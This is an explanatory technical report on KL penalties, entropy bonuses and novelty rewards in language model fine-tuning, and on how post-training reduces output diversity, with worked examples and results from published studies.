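# Overlapping regularizers in language model fine-tuning: KL penalties, entropy bonuses and novelty rewards

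## Fine-tuning with a reward, and the terms added to it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. In one common kind, the model writes outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Models trained this way usually get better at the task, but their outputs also tend to become more alike. Developers therefore add terms to the quantity they maximize, most often a penalty for moving away from the original model, and sometimes also a bonus for randomness or a reward for outputs unlike earlier ones. These terms overlap in their formulas and in the reasons people give for them, yet researchers who use several at once often report that each one helps.

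### The model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the probability of the whole output. So for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over outputs y, written π(y|x). Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, calls such a rule for choosing actions a policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took this view of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They set the policy equal to the pretrained model at the start and then trained it to raise the expected reward

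$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts and r(x,y) is the reward for output y to prompt x.

Expected reward does not measure how varied a policy's answers are. A policy that always writes the same excellent answer has the same expected reward as one that alternates among fifty equally excellent answers. If developers care about the difference, the objective needs another term that depends on it.

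### The training stages

After pretraining, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. This stage uses no reward. A frozen copy of the resulting model often serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and later stages compare the model being trained with it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers picked the better of two summaries of a post, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices. The difference between two summaries' scores gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first, so a summary that scores one point higher has a predicted chance of about 73% of being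 preferred. The researchers then trained the policy to write summaries with high scores. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training. But the reward is a noisy proxy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

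Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new outputs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring each probability as a ratio to the one assigned by the reference policy, which is the original model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a weight β sets how strongly the preference data move the model away from that reference.

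In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's output to determine the reward. For mathematics, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. For code, it can depend on whether the generated code passes a set of tests. Developers train most reasoning models this way. RLVR has no learned reward model to exploit, though an imperfect checker can still leave loopholes.

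RLHF and RLVR commonly share one engine, the policy gradient. The algorithm samples outputs from the current policy, compares each reward with a baseline b, and moves the model's parameters θ along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The update makes sampled outputs that scored above the baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, each correct answer has weight +0.75 in the update and each wrong one has weight −0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method common in reasoning training, computes its baseline from such a group of answers to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that Ziegler and Stiennon used, normally estimates the baseline with another network. Its best-known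 version also clips the update, which limits the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the samples.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The rest of this report repeatedly uses two measurements, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose a prompt asks for a gift idea, and the policy has two possible answers, "a book" with probability 0.9 and "a scarf" with probability 0.1.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of the negative log probability,

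$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x) = -(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.325,$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A policy that splits its answers evenly has entropy ln 2, about 0.693, which is the most that two outcomes allow. A policy that always answers "a book" has entropy zero. What the outcomes are makes no difference: replace "a scarf" with a string of gibberish at the same probability and the entropy stays at 0.325.

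For real outputs, entropy can be measured over different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, separates the entropy of the next token, the entropy of the whole response and the entropy of the final answer extracted from it. Response entropy is the expected sum of next-token entropies along the response. Answer entropy can be low even when response entropy is high, since a model may phrase its solution in many ways and always reach the same answer. The paper also cautions that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable, not that they are correct.

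Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. Let the reference policy answer "a book" with probability 0.8 and "a scarf" with probability 0.2. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. An even split between book and scarf has the highest possible entropy, but its KL divergence from the same reference is 0.223, six times as much. A more spread-out distribution is therefore not necessarily closer to the original model.

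KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. For the even split, swapping policy and reference changes it from 0.223 to 0.193. The names for the two orders are inconsistent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π||π_ref) the forward KL, while Lambert calls it the reverse KL. Writing out the order avoids the confusion. KL(π||π_ref), the usual penalty in RLHF, averages over the policy's own outputs and is large when the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are very unlikely under the reference.

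Because the penalty is an average over the current policy's outputs, it can be estimated with little compute from a sample of them, whereas summing over every possible output is infeasible. The training code samples outputs from the current policy, looks up the log probability of each under both models, and averages the differences.

### The general objective

A regularizer is any penalty or bonus that developers add to the reward objective to shape the policy beyond the task reward. In RLHF, the standard reason to add one is to prevent over-optimization, where training a policy too far on an imperfect reward can make its output worse. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics with plausible steps but a badly wrong answer. Ziegler and colleagues expected their sentiment task to produce incoherent text if nothing kept the policy near the original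 model.

Putting the three regularizers together with the reward gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\alpha\,H(\pi)+\nu\,\mathbb{E}\left[N(y;M)\right],$$

with every term averaged over prompts. Here β is the weight of the KL penalty and α the weight of the entropy bonus. N(y;M) is the novelty reward, with weight ν: a score that is high when output y has little in common with a memory M of outputs the policy has already produced. Setting a weight to zero removes its term. Most training runs use only some of them, and the KL penalty alone is the most common choice in RLHF.

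Novelty rewards are useful in automated red teaming, though rarely in training ordinary assistants. Red teaming is the search for prompts that make a model fail, for example by producing toxic text. To automate it, researchers train one language model to write such prompts for another and reward it for each failure it provokes. Once the red-team model finds a successful attack, it can keep collecting the reward by repeating that attack, so developers learn about one weakness and miss the rest. Because they want many different attacks, they have a reason to penalize repetition.

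The policy-gradient algorithm can apply each term as an adjustment to the reward of a single sampled output. The KL penalty subtracts β times the log of π/π_ref, and the entropy bonus subtracts α times log π. The adjustments for the gift example are as follows.

| Answer | Policy | Reference | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A book | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.118β | +0.105α |
| A scarf | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.693β | +2.303α |

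The KL penalty favors the scarf because the policy now gives that answer half the probability it had in the reference, and the entropy bonus favors it because it is rare. If the memory holds mostly books, a novelty reward favors it too, and all three terms then work against the same narrowing.

A term's weight doesn't fully show how strongly it constrains a training run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments, they used a controller to adjust β during training, raising it when the measured KL divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short.

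### The puzzle

Ziegler and colleagues noted the overlap in 2019, writing that the KL penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus". They also used it to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) repeated the first two reasons, adding that the entropy effect encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. The algebra supports the comparison to an entropy bonus, because the policy's entropy is one of the two terms in the KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also credits the KL penalty with preventing the collapse onto a few top-scoring outputs that pure reward maximization would favor.

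Some papers add an entropy bonus to a KL penalty, though the bonus seems redundant if the penalty already has the same effect. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a red-team model with a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and novelty rewards. The PPO and GRPO baselines in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) combine a KL penalty, to hold the policy near the reference, with an entropy bonus for exploration. In work on recommender systems, *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024) uses the KL term against reward hacking, where a policy exploits loopholes in its reward, and the entropy term for diversity. Other papers treat the two as alternatives. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, lists a KL term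 and an entropy bonus as different ways to control entropy.

Researchers usually justify including a component with an ablation, an experiment that measures what the component contributes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, describes the main designs. A researcher can remove one component from the full system and record the drop in performance (leave-one-out), start from a bare baseline and add components one at a time (add-one-in), or replace a component with a simpler substitute. Ablations of regularizers often show a gain from each term. But Lambert observes that regularizers other than the KL penalty often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next, once developers have found a simpler setup that is stable without them. Why, then, would an ablation show a gain from each of several terms that seem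 to have the same effect?

Part of the trouble is the word "redundant", which covers three separate claims about a pair of terms.

Two terms are redundant at the optimum when one of them, suitably weighted, gives the same best policy as both together. Algebra can settle whether this holds. If the reference policy in the gift example were an even split, the KL divergence would equal 0.693 minus the entropy for every policy, so penalizing KL would be the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so the general case takes more work.

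Redundancy during training is a stricter condition, because one term must be able to replace both along the whole path, including the early steps and the point where the developers stop, which is seldom the optimum. It therefore also depends on how the terms are implemented. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that differentiating the log-ratio on a fixed set of sampled tokens does not in general give the gradient of the KL divergence. Two programs that nominally implement the same penalty can therefore push a model in different directions.

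The remaining claim is that removing a term leaves the measured scores unchanged, within the noise between runs. An ablation can directly show only this kind of redundancy, which does not always coincide with the other two. A benchmark that grades one answer per problem may give the same score to a varied policy and a narrow one. Even when two terms are redundant at the optimum, removing one can lower the scores if the other keeps its old weight and the total pressure on the policy drops.

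## What mode collapse is, and how much diversity fine-tuning removes

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of output even though other kinds would be acceptable. For example, if a model is asked for a gift idea sixteen times and recommends a book every time, the policy has collapsed even if the wording always differs, because a scarf or a concert ticket would have been as good an answer. Always answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is not mode collapse, because no other answer is acceptable.

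Other changes can look like mode collapse. Low token entropy is one, but a model can write predictable sentences and still vary its ideas. A falling error rate also makes outputs more alike, because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. And some models give one kind of answer by default but readily produce other kinds when a user asks for them.

### Measuring diversity

Most measures start from several answers to the same prompt. The simplest ones count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a varied set of answers contains many different ones. Because long texts repeat themselves more by chance, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length:

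$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)},$$

where U is the number of different n-grams among T in total and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The measure is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it is zero when all the answers have the same embedding.

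The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different outputs. For K answers, it takes the K-by-K matrix of cosine similarities, divides it by K, and computes

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

from the eigenvalues λ of the result. Take eight identical answers recommending a book and eight identical answers recommending a scarf, with zero similarity between the two groups. The eigenvalues are ½ and ½, and the score is 2. With fifteen books and one scarf, it is only 1.26, because the rare answer counts for little. The unit needs some care, though. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly, every pair at a cosine distance of 0.12, score about 1.9, nearly the same as two sharply separate groups.

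For tasks with checkable answers, another measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try, and another always solves the same half of the problems, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With sixteen tries, the first model solves nearly every problem and the second still solves half. A flat curve from pass@1 to pass@16 can therefore be a sign of repetitive answers, but it can also mean that the model was already right almost every time.

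These measures can give opposite results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied several of them to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On story-writing prompts, EAD, which measures n-gram diversity, more than tripled from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories were much more similar to one another, even though they used a much wider range of words.

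Embedding distance is the more relevant of the two for mode collapse, but it also has limits. Two proofs of the same theorem may share most of their vocabulary and their conclusion while using different ideas. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes between surface diversity and diversity of approach in mathematical reasoning.

Token entropy is an even less reliable guide. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) give a clearer demonstration in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer in its prompt, and the copy's token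 probabilities serve as feedback on the model's own attempts. They compared this method with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects, with sixteen samples per question and three training seeds. The average results, in percent, were as follows.

| Starting model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
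| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation was better when the model had one try and worse when it had sixteen. Yet on these questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models. (The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In materials science, the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead on both measures.)

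Nicolicioiu and colleagues also built a task that let them count kinds of solution. The model had to find a path through a graph in which each branch consisted of one concept, such as birds or fruits, and the researchers counted the concepts that appeared in 64 sampled paths. Adding a diversity reward to GRPO raised the count considerably, but average token entropy did not distinguish the versions with and without the reward. Self-distillation produced the fewest concepts, even though every method in this task included a KL penalty to the reference policy. The researchers attribute this to the copy of the model acting as teacher, which most strongly favors attempts that resemble the correct answer in its prompt. That answer is usually a common one, so common solutions become more likely and unusual ones less likely.

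### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Olmo 3 is well suited to studying which stages of training reduce diversity, because its developers released the model at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature for every model, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. When a model reasoned before answering, they compared only its final answers.

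The checkpoints are the base model and three lines trained from it. The Think line starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT starts from the Think-SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, without reasoning traces. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in their rewards and length of training.

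The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 for Think and 1.5 for Instruct. Some of the largest losses were on tasks where variety matters for its own sake. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics. Lexical variety rose on the open-ended tasks over the same training, as it did for stories.

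Although the final Think and Instruct models' stories were less varied than the base model's, an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. This training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but it may be a disadvantage for someone who wants sixteen different ones.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine where the loss occurs. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had little diversity left. Instruct's SFT started from the collapsed Think-SFT model, and training on its broader data raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. This fits the idea that two teachers were too few, but the released checkpoints can't isolate that cause because the two lines also differ in whether the data contain reasoning traces, the kinds of task covered and the starting model. All of the evidence comes from one model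 family at one size.

Averages over 15 tasks also hide large changes on individual tasks. For Instruct on GSM8K, SFT removed 39 points, DPO restored 21, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

All these percentages are relative to the base model, which is an imperfect standard. The study sampled from the base model at a lower temperature than its developers recommend, which reduced its embedding distance by about 11%, so the true losses may be somewhat larger. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares generated text with training text for several open model families, including OLMo and Pythia, and finds that the models' outputs vary less, given the same input, than the training text. A model that retains 93% of base diversity therefore retains less than 93% of the diversity in the pretraining data.

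### The stage without a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used no KL penalty, yet it changed average diversity by only a few points, and in Think it increased it. Most of the loss came earlier, from SFT, which has no reward to maximize, and in Instruct also from DPO, which already compares the policy with a reference. These results fit poorly with the usual account, in which maximizing a reward causes the collapse and a KL penalty limits it.

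A KL penalty keeps a model close to a reference policy, usually the model at the start of the stage. By the start of Think's last stage, that model had already lost two thirds of the base model's diversity, so a penalty could have protected only what was left. Regularizing reinforcement learning can't bring back outputs that the reference policy has almost stopped producing.

The study doesn't show that the penalty is useless, however, because it includes no matching run with one. A penalty might have reduced Instruct's 37-point loss on GSM8K. RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model easily keeps its diversity if training barely changes it. RL-Zero's versions solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In a partial exception, longer training on code raised one version's first-try success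 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from under 2% to 67%, while its Vendi score there rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7.

The developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows that the KL divergence from the reference policy grew gradually during reinforcement learning of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Karouzos and colleagues found that average diversity rose slightly over that stage, so a policy can evidently move away from its reference without becoming less diverse.

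Earlier evidence had suggested that reinforcement learning caused the loss of diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. On summarization with 7-billion-parameter models, PPO reduced variety relative to SFT, in both wording and embeddings. Repeated summaries of the same text varied less, and summaries of different texts became more alike.

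The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Comparing PPO with SFT doesn't measure the diversity that SFT had already removed. Kirk and colleagues also used a reward from a model of human preferences, whereas Olmo 3 learns from preferences in its DPO stage and uses reinforcement learning mainly with rewards that a program can check. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the DPO stage also removed a lot of diversity.

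### Losing errors and losing alternatives

Part of the measured loss of diversity is the removal of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance on six tasks with checkable outputs, first over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same. On GSM8K, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this comparison, about 70% of the loss was a narrowing among correct answers rather than the removal of errors.

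In the paper's summary figures, genuine narrowing accounts for 83% of the diversity loss in following format instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), and less than 10% on HumanEval.

The last number is weak evidence that nothing of value was lost. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two to the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems even once in sixteen tries, so its figure rests on few problems. The result also depends on the measure. The average distance between the syntax trees of correct MBPP programs, which capture how the code is built, fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think.

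When a model's correct answers become more alike, users gain less from sampling repeatedly. With a majority vote over sixteen answers, the base model's GSM8K score rose from 56% to 80%, while Think's rose from 93% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think without its reasoning step both got about 49% right on the first try. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as far apart as the other model's, and majority voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the other model.

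That version of Think came from an experiment on format, in which the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model would answer at once. They concluded that this never restored diversity, although their per-task results include an exception in summarization. For Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries got much worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so much of the added diversity probably came from bad summaries.

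If bad outputs can inflate diversity, one remedy is to give them no credit. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed a measure called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs sampled}}.$$

They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify a function's input but not what the function should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as different if their results differed on at least one input. For natural language, they used 100 story prompts and had an AI judge rate quality and similarity.

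On code, preference-tuned models scored 2.3 standard deviations lower than base models of the same family in embedding-based diversity, but 1.3 standard deviations higher in effective semantic diversity. They also had higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models, though most of that advantage came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the difference for DPO alone was not statistically significant. On stories, preference-tuned models again scored lower than base models on the first measure and higher on the second.

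When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the SFT models. Some invented numbers show how a model can have more duplicates and still score higher when all samples are counted. If an SFT model writes 10 valid programs in 32 samples and 9 of them are different, it scores 9/32, or 0.28. If a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs and 15 are different, it scores 15/32, or 0.47, although nearly half of its valid programs are repeats. The tuned model is more useful to someone limited to 32 samples, even though its valid programs are less varied.

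The statistical comparisons for code use a pairwise version of the score. As printed, its formula counts a working program and a crashing one as different, so the score partly reflects the success rate rather than diversity. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both outputs.

### Defaults that a prompt can widen

All of these measurements depend on how researchers prompt the model. Prompts for chat models normally follow a template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same nine tasks, both in the full template and as bare instructions. The tasks ranged from commonsense questions to story completion and requests for a random news item. For most tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts.

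The bare instruction produced more diverse output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding distance on short-story completion rose from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only slightly, and even plain-text speaker labels produced less diverse output than the bare instruction. Token entropy was also lower with the template, especially early in the response.

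The weights were identical in both conditions, so fine-tuning had taught the models a narrower behavior that the template triggers, rather than erasing the missing variety. But the scores don't filter for quality, so some of the extra variety may come from worse answers.

A user's explicit request is a more natural test of what a model can still do. A cooking assistant that suggests meat dishes by default causes little trouble if it switches to vegan recipes when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore separate default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses alternatives unprompted, from loss of steerability, in which it fails to express them even when instructed to. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two options reflecting opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They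 then trained models toward one side of each of six values, with separate runs for the two directions.

SFT of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 produced default collapse within a small fraction of the first epoch. The models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, including questions about areas of life absent from the training set. Steerability started high and declined as training continued. By the end, Llama-3.1 almost never followed instructions for both sides of the same question. The decline came later in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected from a list.

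The models had mostly stopped recognizing which option matched the requested view, rather than recognizing it and not choosing it. A little extra training on recognition questions alone raised the final Llama-3.1 models' steerability from near zero to over 90% and left the default largely unchanged. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result means that a model can appear to have completely lost an alternative that a little training would restore.

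The experiment was deliberately one-sided, while commercial training mixes many objectives, so the size of these effects won't carry over directly. But unlike the Olmo 3 checkpoints, it varied the strength of regularization. Dierking and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed and found that weaker regularization toward the base model made steerability worse, both in DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and in RLHF on Llama-3.1.

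## How reward training concentrates probability

Without a regularizer, the objective is expected reward alone, so a model that always gives the same good answer can score as high as one that gives many. In the gift example, if "a book" and "a scarf" both earn a reward of 1 and a blank answer earns 0, every mixture of the first two has an expected reward of 1. The mixture the model ends up with therefore depends on how training proceeds, and training tends to lead to a single answer.

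### How an early lead grows

Let each answer have a score θ, called a logit, with its probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. In GRPO, a sample's advantage is its reward minus the average reward $\bar r$ of its group of G answers. In a simple version of the algorithm, the logit of answer i changes by

$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac{\eta}{G}\,n_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where η is the step size and $n_i$ is the number of times the answer appears in the group. A book and a scarf have the same advantage per sample, but the answer with more samples gets the larger update.

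The table shows three updates with groups of eight and a step size of 4, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see.

| Update | Samples: book, scarf, blank | Advantage of a good answer | P(book) | P(scarf) | P(blank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 2 | +0.25 | 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1 | +0.125 | 0.554 | 0.406 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.554 | 0.406 | 0.040 |

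The book took the lead by chance in the first update. The second group was close to what we would expect from the new probabilities, but the book still went from 28% more likely than the scarf to 37% more likely. In the third group every answer was good, so all the advantages were zero and nothing changed.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about where this process ends. The theorem concerns a bandit, a problem in which each choice earns an immediate reward and has no later effects. There are K good outputs with reward 1 and one bad output with reward 0, each with its own logit. If the updates follow GRPO or REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with a sufficiently small step size and no KL penalty, then the probability of one of the good outputs converges to 1 with probability 1. Chance and the starting probabilities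 determine which one.

For GRPO, the reason is the one in the example: every update that changes anything favors the leader on average. For REINFORCE without a baseline, the theorem is too strong. Its proof requires the average odds against the leader to fall, but the inequality used to show this points the other way. Suppose only the two good answers, the book and the scarf, remain, and the book has probability p. Sampling the book raises its log odds by 2η(1−p), and sampling the scarf lowers them by 2ηp. Weighted by how often each happens, these changes cancel, so the policy never settles on one answer for good. It gives almost only one answer for longer and longer periods, but eventually switches. Still, after a long run, a developer would most likely find a collapsed policy.

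### Is the objective itself to blame?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse doesn't need sampling luck at all. They follow the exact gradient of expected reward in continuous time, which removes the noise. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes then changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,\qquad a_i=r_i-\bar r,$$

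where $\bar r$ is now the policy's expected reward. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one therefore pulls further ahead.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective, regardless of exploration or entropy regularization. Their equation supports a weaker conclusion. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the exact gradient does not change the policy, so collapse in that case requires noise. In the gift example, the advantage of a good answer equals the probability of a blank one. The pressure toward one answer therefore weakens as blank answers become rarer, and the ratio between the two good answers grows much more slowly than the exponential rate the paper describes. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus would also add terms to the equation.

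Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the multiplier, and the policy comes to rest at

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

In the gift example, half the recommendations would be books, half would be scarves and none would be blank. If a book earned 1 and a scarf 0.5, the policy would still recommend a scarf a third of the time. That may suit a search for many candidate molecules, but it is less suitable for an assistant that should give its best answer.

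In one test, an agent moved through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training, but almost all of its final samples ended at the one with 35 paths. With the scaled rewards, the policy kept reaching both, though it still settled on a few paths to each. Language models may have a similar bias toward kinds of answers that can be worded in more ways.

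Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have known, finite sets of valid answers. All methods included a KL penalty. Compared with ordinary GRPO, scaling raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in Boolean logic. The gain depends on tuning. The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and sets a floor on the estimate. Across 15 combinations of group size and floor in causal inference, the share ranged from 18% to 44%, so the 44% reported above is the best of the 15 results.

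A bandit model also doesn't capture the fact that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyzes the effect of this sharing when a model trains without correct answers and rewards itself. Sharpening on each problem slows as the number of training problems increases, but a tendency shared across problems grows at a rate that doesn't depend on that number. More data therefore doesn't necessarily prevent collapse, although the paper also identifies a kind of sharing under which it can help. These results may not carry over to training with true rewards.

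### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

RLVR researchers more often track token-level entropy, and they use the term "entropy collapse" when it falls towards zero. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of this collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems. The model's average token entropy was about 0.37 before training. The table gives its entropy after training with GRPO and several variants.

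| Training | Final token entropy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 |
| Upper clipping threshold raised from 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.539 |
| Lower clipping threshold raised from 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Lower clipping threshold reduced from 0.20 to 0.12 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
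| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 |

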